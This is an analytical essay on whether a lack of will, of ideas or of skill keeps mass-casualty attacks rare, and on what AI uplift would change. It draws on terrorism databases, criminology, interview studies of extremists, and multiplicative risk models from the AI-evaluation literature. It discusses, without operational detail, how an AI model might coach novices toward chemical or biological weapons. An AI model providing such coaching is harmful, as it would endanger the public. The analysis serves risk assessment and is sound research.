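# Is ideation or execution the bottleneck AI would remove for attackers?

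## The question and the terms it needs

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people at once. Such attacks are rare in most countries, although knives, vehicles and crowded places are everywhere and in some countries guns are easy to buy. The three main possible explanations are that few people want to commit such an attack, that few think of an effective way to do it, and that few of those who try can carry it through. Which explanation is right has become a practical question with the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). A chatbot that suggests methods and one that coaches a beginner through a difficult task would remove different obstacles, so the people who test AI models for danger have to decide which ability to look for.

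The puzzle predates chatbots. In 2010, days after a failed car bombing in New York's Times Square, the security technologist Bruce Schneier observed in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* that weapons and crowded targets are easy to find, and that someone willing to die could prepare an attack in a few days. He asked why the United States had nevertheless been so safe since 2001.

### How rare attacks are

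The best-known count of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland. It holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) reports nearly 8,500 attacks in 2019 and more than 20,300 deaths, including 5,460 attackers. For 2020, START counted 8,348 attacks and 22,847 deaths. The series in Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* (2023) stops at 2021. START has since had to look for donors and subscribers after abruptly losing federal grants.

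For current figures, the usual substitute is the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which draws on a commercial database, TerrorismTracker. It records 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths for 2025, the lowest death toll since that series began in 2007. The drop from START's totals is partly real and partly due to differences in how the databases count, so trends within one database are more reliable than comparisons between databases. For example, Development Services Group's *2024 GTTAC Annual Snapshot Summary*, written for the US State Department, lists 1,852 incidents in Israel alone in 2024, about half of what the Institute's figures imply for the whole world that year.

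More than half of the 140,000 attacks in START's database by 2016 caused no deaths, according to The New York Times' *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?* (2016). In the United States in 2019, 84 per cent of 64 attacks caused no deaths, not counting attackers. Deaths are concentrated in a few attacks. PRI (2017) reported that 72 attacks in 2016, half a per cent of the year's total, killed 50 people or more, and that only two of them took place in the West. The twenty deadliest attacks of 2025 were under one per cent of all attacks that year but caused 1,284 deaths, or 23 per cent of the total.

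All twenty took place in sub-Saharan Africa, mostly at the hands of armed groups that raid barracks and villages. These groups already have fighters and weapons, so their violence is unsurprising, but the low level of violence elsewhere needs explaining. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, only one per cent of the deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries in conflict. The United States had 13 attacks, which killed 28 people, half of them in a single vehicle attack. START found that nine of the 191 attacks in Western Europe in 2019 killed or injured at least four people, and five of those nine involved knives or other blades.

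The threshold for "mass-casualty" varies across these figures. START's figure for Western Europe uses four people killed or injured, while PRI's uses 50 dead. START also leaves out violence without a political or social aim, so it omits most American school shootings and attacks on crowds motivated by a private grudge. An AI model could help those attackers as readily as it could help terrorists.

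### Three explanations

One explanation for the rarity of attacks is a lack of intent. Hardly anyone decides to kill strangers and stays committed until the day of the attack. Schneier gave this more weight than the difficulty of the attack, and wrote that terrorists are far rarer than most people think. If he is right, better advice from an AI model would change little, because few people would use it. The capabilities to worry about would be persuading someone that killing is justified and stopping someone from dropping the plan. A model with these capabilities might also talk people out of attacking.

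A shortage of ideas, which is not among Schneier's reasons, would produce the same low count. On this view, some people have the will and ordinary competence to attack, but they imitate what they have seen in the news, settle on a method that kills few, or think of nothing workable and give up. AI would then matter even to attackers who gain no skill from it, since one good suggestion early on could turn an attack that would kill one person into one that kills many. Methods and targets should become more varied and deaths per attack should rise, even if attackers are no better trained.

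According to the execution explanation, the difficulty comes after the choice. Schneier thought the attack itself was the easiest part, and that the hard part was putting together the people, plot and materials without making a mistake. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* adds that most attempts fail or are foiled by the authorities. The Institute for Economics & Peace puts the foiled share at 68 per cent for plots by adults alone between 2022 and 2025, and at 97 per cent for plots that involved a minor. Those rates cover only recorded plots and leave out people who lost interest at the start, so they are decent evidence that execution is hard but weak evidence that it is the main reason attacks are rare. If it is the main reason, the AI capability that matters is patient help with each step and with whatever goes wrong. That help would have the largest effect on attacks with weapons that take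 training to make, and almost no effect on knife attacks.

The answer may differ between kinds of attack. Schneier thought terrorism was easy for a loner but hard for an organisation that wants a spectacular result in the United States. He also gave a reason that overlaps more than one of the explanations. After September 11, 2001, small attacks no longer impressed a group's backers, so ambitious groups passed over the easy ones. Someone may therefore be willing to carry out a catastrophic attack but not a small one such as a stabbing.

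### The terms

A burglary illustrates the difference between intent, ideation and execution. Intent is the settled will to carry out the act, including the resolve to persist until attempting it. A man short of money forms it when he resolves to steal. Ideation is thinking of the act and choosing its method and target. The man remembers that a family down the road is on holiday, and decides to break in through their back window. Execution is everything after that choice. The burglar has to find a bag, get in, keep out of the neighbours' sight, carry the goods away and sell them. For an attack, execution covers obtaining materials, building, staying undetected and carrying the attack out.

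The attack chain is the sequence of steps from intent to harm, all of which must succeed. The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the step that would raise expected harm most if it became easier. Writers on AI risk sometimes start the chain at different steps. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, starts the chain for a biological weapon with ideation, so its diagram leaves out the will to attack.

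Uplift is how much an AI model adds to an attacker's ability beyond what other available tools already give. If a retired locksmith advises a burglar, the uplift is the difference between the burglar's chances with the locksmith and his chances with the manuals and videos he could have found anyway. If a window was left open, the uplift is zero because he could get in without help. Uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) quotes the baseline adopted by the AI company Anthropic, which was the level of risk that already comes from things like search engines and textbooks.

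Karnofsky described the ideal measurement in an earlier paper, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Experimenters would instruct determined, reasonably talented people with no deep expertise to produce and release a particular weapon. All of them would have moderate time and money, basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and some would also have the AI model. The experimenters would then compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment, so evaluators substitute harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, sets of questions. Even the ideal version would measure only execution, because the experimenters supply both the intent and the choice of weapon.

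Such participants are novices, people with little or no training in the field an attack would draw on. They may mainly lack tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing, like an experienced burglar's sense of which dark house is empty.

### Tools from criminology

Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades in ordinary crime, where there are enough cases to test an idea properly. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979. They argued that a crime takes place when a motivated offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian, which can be anyone whose presence would discourage the act, such as a neighbour or a passer-by. They wanted to explain why burglary and theft had risen in the United States while incomes and schooling improved. They attributed the rise to more homes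 standing empty during the day and valuable goods becoming lighter to carry, changes that could increase crime even if the number of offenders stayed the same.

Cohen and Felson's theory implies that the number of mass-casualty attacks is not a reliable measure of how many people intend to commit them, because changes in targets and guardians alone can change the number of attacks. The theory is also limited here because it takes the offender's motivation as given, and whether motivation is scarce is part of the dispute.

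Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed the rational choice perspective on crime in the 1980s. It holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, though hurriedly and with poor information, and differently for each type of crime. A burglar who finds a dog in the yard may try the next house or go home. If would-be attackers think at all like this, their intent depends partly on how hard the attack looks, and someone who believes that an AI model can do the hard part may form an intent they would not otherwise have formed. The number of people with intent today could then be a poor guide to the number who would have it if the task looked easy. The perspective fits less well where the offender expects to die, since prison does not deter that person, but the prospect of failing beforehand still counts against trying.

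Cornish added the crime script in 1994. He took from cognitive psychology the idea that people remember routine events as a sequence of scenes, such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. A crime also has scenes, from preparation to getaway, and each needs its own tools, places and people. Listing the scenes of a burglary shows how many points there are at which it can fail. A script for an attack describes the execution part of the chain in detail, so we can ask fairly exactly which scenes advice would improve. A chatbot can explain and plan, but it can't supply a burglar with a van or stop a neighbour from seeing the break-in. Scripts are relevant to ideation too, because an offender who copies a known crime gets the choice of method and the list of steps together.

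### The two populations

The question matters for AI because of an argument about chemical and biological weapons, with which attacks are rarer still. In an appendix to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky argues that a person with the right experience could make some of these weapons on a modest budget and without especially scarce materials. Such a person might also be able to guide a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at pictures and video. Few people have this expertise. Karnofsky cites an estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus. Even fewer have the expertise and also want to use it this way. A model that could stand in for these experts would give any determined user expert guidance, which would multiply the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

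Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million has the will, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, 8,000 have the will and 80,000 have the skill, but the expected number with both is 0.08, so probably nobody has both. If everyone had the skill, 8,000 people would have both. If scientific training tends to come with a career and colleagues that a person would not give up, the expected number today is below 0.08 and the increase would be larger.

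Karnofsky turned the argument into a test. His *Sketch* lists six capabilities that should trigger strong precautions, and the first is being able to coach someone without expertise through building and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic power. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes this person more exactly, as someone with probably a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. The model has the capability if its advice gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. None of the six capabilities is the ability to think of an attack. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Karnofsky quotes, was broader. Its rationale put ideation and execution under a single threshold, mentioning both a model that suggests plausible attack strategies and one that gives detailed instructions.

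The argument assumes that would-be attackers lack skill. Karnofsky acknowledges that experts disagree about how accessible biological weapons are, and that tight controls on key materials could keep these weapons out of reach even of people with expert advice. The obstacle would then be obtaining materials, which is a part of execution that advice would not help with. The argument's other assumption, that people have the will to attack, gets less attention. Nobody knows the real number that corresponds to the 8,000, but the terrorism figures suggest that it may be small, since anyone in a peaceful country who wants to attack a crowd already has simple means of doing so, and very few people use them. These figures could miss people who want a catastrophe but have no interest in a stabbing, because they would not appear in any database until a catastrophe came within reach. Even they would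 have to think of using a biological weapon, and prefer it to a rifle, before expert advice on making one could help them.

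## How the three constraints combine

An attack needs a willing person, a workable idea and the skill to carry it out, and all three can be scarce at the same time. A short formula helps to show what AI could change. For one country in one year:

Successful attacks = N × q × r × s

N is the number of people willing to attack. A share q of them settle on a mass-casualty method, a share r of those persist until they make an attempt, and a share s of the attempts succeed. The expected harm for the year is the product of these four numbers and the mean harm of a successful attack.

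N and r both represent intent, which includes the resolve to persist, while q represents ideation and s represents execution. If the police arrest someone who has begun buying materials, the plot counts as a failed attempt and lowers s. If someone gives up before starting because the task looks too hard, that lowers r, even though the difficulty lies in execution.

### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that N = 1,000, q = 0.2, r = 0.05 and s = 0.1. Then 200 people settle on a mass-casualty method, ten of them attempt an attack and one succeeds. The table gives the number of successes a year when only one factor changes.

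| Factor | Starting value | Successes if it doubles | Successes if the limit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, people willing | 1,000 | 2 | no fixed ceiling |
| q, share who settle on a mass-casualty method | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| r, share who persist to an attempt | 0.05 | 2 | 20 |
| s, share of attempts that succeed | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the number of attacks, but a smaller share can grow by a larger multiple before it reaches 1. Removing the limit on persistence would therefore multiply attacks by 20, while removing the limit on ideas would multiply them by only five. N is a number of people, so it can rise above 1. If N is 1,000 in a country of 50 million, it could grow 50,000-fold, so in theory a machine that persuaded people to attack could increase attacks the most.

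The bottleneck also depends on how far AI can move each factor. Suppose a chatbot's suggested methods triple q to 0.6. The chatbot raises s only from 0.1 to 0.15, because advice does not supply materials, and it does not affect whether people persist. The rise in q alone would give three successes a year, while the rise in s alone would give 1.5. Ideation would be the bottleneck for this chatbot, even though q had the least room to rise.

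If the chatbot did both, there would be 4.5 successes a year, 3.5 more than before. The two changes made separately would add only 2.5 in total. Many of the experts Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly described the barriers to biological attacks as layers of defence with holes in them. Removing one layer matters less when the others are strong, and removing several multiplies the effect.

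Righetti's own model has six factors and covers only a lone attacker who starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome the obstacles outside it, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. He then supposes that AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti assumes are less likely to try.

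His 90 per cent ranges are wide and overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI coach and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. He also rates the evidence as low for both laboratory skill and the share who would try. Those are the factors in dispute, so his result is more useful for showing how the factors multiply than for estimating the danger.

### When one factor moves another

The multiplication is exact only if each share describes the people who passed the previous step. Using averages for a wider group can give a badly wrong result. Suppose 20 of the 200 people who have settled on a method are disciplined. One in four of them persists to an attempt, and 55 per cent of their attempts succeed. Among the other 180, one in 36 persists and 5 per cent of attempts succeed. Each group makes five attempts, so the overall rate of persistence is still 0.05, and the success rate would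 still be 0.1 if all 200 tried. Multiplying by those averages gives one expected success a year, but the correct figure is three, because the disciplined people are more likely both to persist and to succeed.

Analysts who set priorities for protecting American infrastructure have similarly calculated risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that such methods can be a poor guide to where protection would reduce risk most.

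The choice of method affects the other factors too, so better ideas without better skill can make an attacker less dangerous. Suppose a simple attack has a 0.5 chance of killing five people, so its expected deaths are 2.5. A complex attack meant to kill 100 has higher expected deaths only if its chance of success exceeds one in 40. If an attacker has a one in 100 chance of succeeding with the complex plan, its expected deaths are 1. A chatbot that persuades this attacker to choose the complex plan over the simple one, and gives no further help, reduces expected deaths by 1.5.

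Help with execution reverses the result. Suppose coaching raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 for the simple attack and from 0.01 to 0.05 for the complex one. Expected deaths are then 3 for an attacker who receives only the coaching and keeps to the simple plan, and 5 for one who receives both the idea and the coaching. The idea therefore raises expected deaths by two-thirds when the attacker is also coached, although without coaching it left them unchanged or lowered them. A test of only one of the two abilities would miss most of the combined effect.

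The calculation leaves some things out. A failed complex attack may still kill a few people, and someone whose grand plan collapses may attack with a knife instead. But a complex plan usually takes longer, which gives the attacker more time to lose motivation and the police more time to notice. An average also doesn't distinguish many small attacks from one very large one, which governments may fear more even when the expected deaths are equal.

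If an attacker wanted to kill as many people as possible and judged the odds correctly, a new idea could only raise expected harm or leave it unchanged, because the attacker would never switch to a worse plan. Better ideas can lower harm only if attackers overrate their own skill or want something besides deaths, such as a spectacle. Both are plausible, since the rational choice perspective describes hurried decisions and Schneier points out that ambitious groups pass over small attacks.

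The US government faced the same problem in a much larger model. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using a tree of possible events that divided an attack into 17 stages. According to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of a 2008 report by a committee of the US National Academies, each outcome at each stage had a probability, and analysts multiplied the probabilities along every path through the tree. Many paths ended early with no attack, for instance because production failed or the authorities stepped in.

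The committee's main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. Real terrorists adapt their means and pick targets that suit their aims. A later chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposed replacing these probabilities with the assumption that the attacker always makes the choice with the most expected damage. In the example above, this attacker would stay with the simple attack until the complex one's chance of success passed one in 40, and then switch completely. A small gain in skill near that point would change the method as well as the result. The committee acknowledged that some terrorists have other priorities, but if they do, the defender suffers less than the model predicts. The assumption is therefore cautious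 for planning defences, but it does little to explain why past attacks were so rare.

### Long chains and weakest links

The factor s combines a series of steps, and the number of steps affects who is likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps from intent to release. They assumed that an actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for actors with few resources, climbs steeply around some level of power and flattens out near certainty. They also assumed that power follows a power-law distribution, with many weak actors and very few strong ones.

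They found that if an attack did occur, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, although weak actors are far more numerous. But with fewer steps, weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the likely source. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing any step, and one strong actor has a 0.9 chance. With four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for all the weak actors together and 0.66 for the strong one. With three steps, it is 1 for the weak actors and 0.73 for the strong one. Removing one step therefore multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by ten but raises the strong actor's by only about 11%. An AI model that did a whole step for its users could change who attacks, as well as how often.

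Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, apply this reasoning to an AI model that designs proteins. They are responding to Peppin and colleagues, who doubt that such tools add much to real-world risk. They judge that the model could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, and argue that this in effect shortens the chain. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the attacker must still complete all seven steps. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the actor is limited mainly by the hardest one. Easing four steps would therefore do little if the hardest were among the other three.

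A pure weakest-link model is the extreme case, where only the most restrictive factor counts, whereas under multiplication improving any factor helps. In the worked example, the most restrictive factor is persistence (r), at 0.05, so raising q or s would achieve nothing. Doubling r to 0.1 would help, but r would then equal s, and any further gain would require raising both.

The two models give similar answers when one step is much harder than the others. Suppose an attacker has a 0.95 chance of completing each of four steps and a 0.001 chance of completing a fifth. Making the four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance of success by less than a quarter, while raising the hard step to 0.01 would multiply it by ten.

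Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks biological catastrophe is a case of this kind. He argues that for a new organism, finding out whether it would spread in the real world is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. In his view, neither better biotechnology nor AI removes this obstacle, because the missing information has to be gathered from the environment, which only an actor with large resources could do. His figures come from reasoning rather than measurement, and his argument covers only new organisms that spread widely. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed saw no single technical step that would block every attempt.

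For mass-casualty attacks in general, multiplying the constraints seems a better starting point than a weakest-link model, which suits one person facing one impassable obstacle, such as a material that nobody will sell. Obstacles differ from person to person. Some people have the materials but no plan, and others have a plan but lose their nerve, so help with almost any step will let a few more of them carry out an attack.

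### Why attack counts do not settle the question

Inferring the size of each factor from the record of attacks is harder. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a coarser formula for catastrophic terrorism, in which expected harm is attempt rate times success rate times severity. The attempt rate corresponds to N × q × r, the success rate to s and severity to mean harm. This formula suits the available data, since databases record attempts and outcomes but not intentions. However, it merges scarce will and scarce ideas into one number, the attempt rate. Ideation also affects both the attempt rate and severity, because a new idea can prompt an attempt that would not otherwise have happened or make an attempt deadlier.

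Kempkey and colleagues use the formula to sort the ways AI and smaller wars could increase the danger. Fighters who bring practical skills home from a war mainly raise the success rate. AI help with planning could also raise the success rate, and it could raise the attempt rate by bringing in people who lacked training or support. Kempkey and colleagues call each of these increases a realistic possibility in the near term and likely or probable later. They think a rise in severity is less likely, because attackers would still have to obtain materials, build something and avoid detection. They also forecast, with little confidence, that AI could affect all three factors by helping armed groups coordinate.

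These ratings express confidence that a factor will rise, not how much it will rise. Equal ratings for attempts and success therefore do not mean that AI would affect both equally, and they cannot identify the bottleneck.

Kempkey and colleagues lean towards execution as the historical limit, because bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. The lack of a surge is fair evidence that written instructions are not enough, but there would also have been no surge if hardly anyone who read the manuals wanted to bomb a crowd.

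The difficulty is general, because very different populations can produce the same record. The worked example had ten attempts and one success from 1,000 willing people. The same record would come from 100 willing people who all have a mass-casualty method in mind, if one in ten persists and one attempt in ten succeeds. It would also come from 10,000 willing people of whom only 2 per cent settle on such a method, if they persist and succeed at the same rates as in the worked example. A chatbot that supplied ideas would add no attacks in the population of 100, where everyone already has a method, but could multiply attacks by up to 50 in the population of 10,000.

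Each explanation predicts a different pattern in more detailed data. If will is scarce, there should be few attempts of any kind, including attacks that need no skill. If ideas are scarce, attempts should jump after a new method is publicized, although publicity may also make more people want to attack. If execution is the obstacle, there should be many botched attempts for every success.

Several things blur these patterns, including attackers switching to easier methods. Suppose that 100 people want to bomb a crowd and each has a one in ten chance of succeeding. If all of them tried, the record would contain about 90 failed bombings, and execution would be the obvious obstacle. If 90 of them recognised the difficulty and used knives instead, the record would contain about nine failed bombings, one successful bombing and 90 stabbings. The attackers would then seem to lack imagination, even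 though most of them chose knives because they lacked the skill to carry out a bombing.

People who give up before making an attempt leave no trace. In the worked example, 190 of the 200 people with a mass-casualty method in mind never make an attempt. If most of them stopped because the method looked too difficult, the obstacle is execution. But a researcher who sees only the ten attempts in a country of millions could easily conclude that almost nobody wants to attack.

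Police stings distort the record in the other direction, since an undercover seller can turn a vague wish into a recorded plot. Stings can also stop an attack that would have succeeded. Kempkey and colleagues describe a Frenchman who tried to buy rifles and explosives in Ukraine before the 2016 European football championship. The soldier he approached alerted the security service, which let the purchase go ahead and then arrested the buyer. The case is good evidence of intent, but nobody can know whether he would have found another seller.

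When successes are this rare, chance also makes it hard to tell whether the underlying danger has changed. If successes occur independently at an average of one a year, about 26 per cent of years will have two or more even when the danger stays the same. If AI doubled the average to two, about 41 per cent of years would still have one or none, so a real doubling could go unnoticed for several years.

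## Whether attackers lack the will

If will is the scarce factor, even attacks that need no skill should be rare. In March 2006 Mohammed Taheri-Azar, a recent graduate of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, drove a rented car into a crowd of students there, injuring nine people and killing nobody. In *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman was less puzzled by the attack than by how rare such attacks were. Several million Muslims lived in the United States, and Taheri-Azar appeared to be the first of them to try it. Two possible copycats followed in the next five years. The method was publicly known, since a manual for Islamist militants that appeared online in 2006 listed it among 14 simple ones.

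### How few people attack

Kurzman's explanation in *The Missing Martyrs* is that hardly any Muslims want to take part. He calculates that global Islamist groups such as al-Qaeda recruited fewer than one Muslim in 15,000 over 25 years, and fewer than one in 100,000 after September 11, 2001. He gives five reasons. Most Muslims oppose attacks on civilians, and much of the remaining support is a pose. Militants who do want to fight often prefer local groups such as the Taliban, and far more religious conservatives prefer elections. Attacks that kill Muslims also drive supporters away. After a bombing at a wedding in Amman, the share of Jordanians with a favourable view of al-Qaeda fell by two-thirds.

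Al-Qaeda had trouble finding enough people for the September 11 attacks. US officials testified that only 19 hijackers took part because the organiser, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, could not find and send more. A White House official said that the group had dropped a simultaneous attack on the West Coast for lack of qualified people. But Mohammed told a journalist that he had scores of volunteers and had difficulty finding some who knew the West, so part of the shortage was of suitable people rather than willing ones.

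Kurzman's figures are also rates, and a tiny rate in a large population can still mean many people. One in 100,000 of a billion people is 10,000, and he estimated that several thousand Muslim terrorists were active worldwide in 2011. He thought most of them were incompetent, and he attributed the absence of attacks with weapons of mass destruction to their difficulty. His argument that few people have the will to attack is therefore strongest for simple attacks in peaceful countries.

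Just after the London Bridge attack of June 2017, the terrorism specialist Brian Jenkins estimated how rarely extremist sympathy leads to violence. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), he compared the 25 homegrown jihadists who had carried out attacks in the United States since September 11 with a pool of 60,000 men with extremist views. That is one attacker for every 2,400 men over nearly 16 years. The American attacks had killed about five people each, so Jenkins reckoned that 60,000 attackers would have killed 300,000 people, whereas the actual toll was under 100.

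The pool comes from opinion polls. Jenkins applied a Pew Research Center finding, that 5 per cent of American Muslims viewed violent jihadists favourably, to an estimated 3.3 million Muslims. That gives 165,000 people, or roughly 60,000 after excluding women and children. But holding a favourable opinion is very different from planning an attack. Kurzman cites a 2006 survey in which 24 per cent of Americans considered attacks on civilians justified, and nobody would count a quarter of the country as potential terrorists.

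Only 1 per cent of the Muslims in the polls thought suicide bombing and similar tactics were often justified, which would make a smaller pool of about 12,000 men. The number of people who tried should also be larger than 25, because Jenkins says the authorities had thwarted more than three-quarters of plots, most of which involved one person. If 100 people tried, that is still fewer than one in 100 of the smaller pool. However, both pools contain sympathisers, while N in the formula counts people willing to attack. The calculation therefore measures how rarely sympathy leads to an attack, and N remains unknown.

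In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart list 124 plots by Islamist extremists against targets in the United States between September 11 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 of them in some form and killed people in ten. Mueller and Stewart conclude that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because terrorists "don't exist there".

Mueller and Stewart consider several other explanations. Security measures may have put attackers off aircraft and military bases, but a determined person could easily find another target. The authorities stopped 97 plots, but Mueller and Stewart guess that letting them run would only have raised the yearly death toll from six to 12 or perhaps 18. Marc Sageman, who followed American plots from inside the intelligence services, knew of no significant foiled plot that the government had kept secret. Clever terrorists might be waiting,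 but the longer they wait, the more likely the police are to find them. The authorities have also jailed many people who talked about attacks but had done too little for a terrorism charge. Most soon went free, and according to Mueller and Stewart none of them then attempted an attack.

The same figures are also evidence of poor execution, since only 8 per cent of the plots killed anyone. Mueller and Stewart describe most of the plotters as naive and inept, and some got as far as they did only with the help of FBI infiltrators. Jenkins, whom they quote, faults both will and skill, calling terrorists' numbers small, "their determination limp, and their competence poor". If every plot had succeeded, there would have been 12 times as many deadly attacks, but that is still only about eight a year in a country of 330 million people. Such a low number is good evidence that few people attempt attacks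 of ordinary size.

However, it covers only one ideology. Mueller and Stewart's own comparison of risks includes mass public shootings unrelated to terrorism, which killed 433 people in the United States between 1999 and 2013. That is 29 deaths a year, compared with eight a year from terrorism of all kinds between 2002 and 2016. Counts of terrorists therefore leave out many people who are willing to commit mass murder.

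### Why radicalised people stop short

*Non-involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman, 2020) points out that most people who adopt extremist views never act on them, or act only by raising money or spreading propaganda. Research on terrorism has mostly studied the people who did attack, which makes it hard to learn what stopped everyone else.

For *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists*, Simi, Windisch and Sporer (2016) interviewed 34 former members of violent white supremacist groups, 30 men and four women. They started with Simi's contacts from years of fieldwork and with former extremists who had spoken publicly, then asked each person to suggest others. The interviews usually lasted three to six hours and covered the person's life from their earliest memories, and the researchers read the transcripts for recurring themes. They defined mass-casualty violence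 as attacks that could kill many people, typically from a distance, such as bombings and shooting rampages, and set no minimum number of deaths. None of the 34 had carried out such an attack, although 30 counted as violent extremists.

Simi and Windisch's 2018 article, *Why Radicalization Fails*, named five barriers. The table matches them with the counts in the 2016 report, which grouped the same obstacles slightly differently.

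| Barrier | What happened | Interviewees, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty violence seen as counterproductive | The group condemned it as bad for its image and politics | 6 |
| Preference for interpersonal violence | They admired fist fights and despised killing from a distance | 11 |
| Changes in focus and availability | Drink and drugs took over | 12 |
| | Children, partners or work took over | 13 |
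| Internal conflict | They saw members break the movement's own rules | 8 |
| | They tired of fights among white supremacists | 15 |
| Moral apprehension | They could not justify killing people they saw as innocent | 18 |

The counts overlap because 21 people met more than one barrier. One man carried a bomb into a church, saw the people inside and gave up the plan. Another credited methamphetamine with saving his life, because finding the next dose became all he cared about. Eight interviewees named their children as the reason they held back.

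In the formula, a preference for fist fights lowers q, the share who settle on a mass-casualty method. Having children or a conscience mostly lowers r, the share who persist. Heavy drinking also lowers r, but it impairs planning too, so it is partly a problem of execution.

None of the five barriers is a lack of ideas or skill. This is only weak evidence that the extremists had plenty of both, because the researchers looked for social and psychological obstacles and left external ones to other studies. Former extremists also have a reason to remember a troubled conscience more readily than fear or incompetence. The sample leaves out anyone who is still committed, died in an attack or would never agree to an interview. Those may be the most determined people, who matter most for a rare and very deadly attack. The street fighters who make up most of the sample may also be a poor guide to who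 would carry out a mass-casualty attack, since the person in the sample who came closest to one had no history of violence.

Comparing people who attacked with people who did not removes part of this problem. *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2024) compared 103 extremists who attacked with 103 who did not, all from Europe and North America, to find the risk and protective factors that separate them. *More Alike Than Unlike* (Stefanska, 2026) compared violent and non-violent offenders among 163 men imprisoned in England and Wales for terrorism or extremist crimes. The violent men more often had a history of violence, difficult relationships and attitudes that favoured violence, while the non-violent men more often had a major mental disorder. The differences in attitude fit the view that will separates the two groups, although a prison sample includes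 only people whom the police caught.

Groups hold back from violence, as individuals do. *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus* (Busher and Bjørgo, 2020), from an issue of *Perspectives on Terrorism* that the two edited on the subject, defines restraint as a process in which militants choose to drop, reduce or limit an attack or campaign. It describes five "internal brakes" that Busher and two colleagues had found in earlier case studies. Members may argue that more violence would backfire, that it is wrong, that it does not fit who they are, that some of their supposed enemies could be allies, or that it would endanger the organisation.

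Graham Macklin's article in the issue covers the British extreme right in the 1990s, which had plenty of violent rhetoric and the technical means to act on it, yet killed fewer people than it seemed able to. The British National Party was trying to win elections, while a militant fringe called Combat 18 fought anti-fascists in the streets. Restraint sometimes failed because the moderates were too weak to control the fringe.

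Tore Bjørgo and Jacob Ravndal studied the Nordic Resistance Movement, a National Socialist organisation that wants a revolution and expects to need violence for it. They found that its leaders have no moral objection in principle to mass murder in the future. The leaders hold back for now because violence would reduce their popular support and could lead to a ban and prison sentences. This restraint is much less reassuring than a moral objection would be, because it could disappear if the leaders changed their view of what violence would achieve.

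Moral objections to killing can also depend on circumstances. Steven Windisch and colleagues interviewed 91 former white supremacists in North America. Most had regarded killing as wrong or politically useless, but they could come to accept it as self-defence in a coming "racial holy war". Donald Holbrook read private online conversations among British jihadist sympathisers and found steady support for mass-casualty terrorism, along with arguments about whom to target. Those arguments may have changed who was targeted without reducing the violence.

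### When difficulty looks like a lack of will

Busher and Bjørgo's definition of restraint includes holding back because an attack would probably fail. A study that uses this definition would therefore count some people as unwilling even though, as the rational choice perspective suggests, they might go ahead if AI made success look more likely.

Taheri-Azar's route to his attack suggests how small obstacles could stop a less stubborn attacker. He first wanted to join insurgents in Afghanistan or Iraq, but visa rules discouraged him. He thought of becoming a military pilot, but his eyesight was too poor. He then planned a shooting, but gave up on the pistol he wanted when he learned that three friends would have to vouch for his character. He could have bought a rifle after some paperwork. Each of these small obstacles was enough to make him change his plan, but he kept going until he found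 something he could do.

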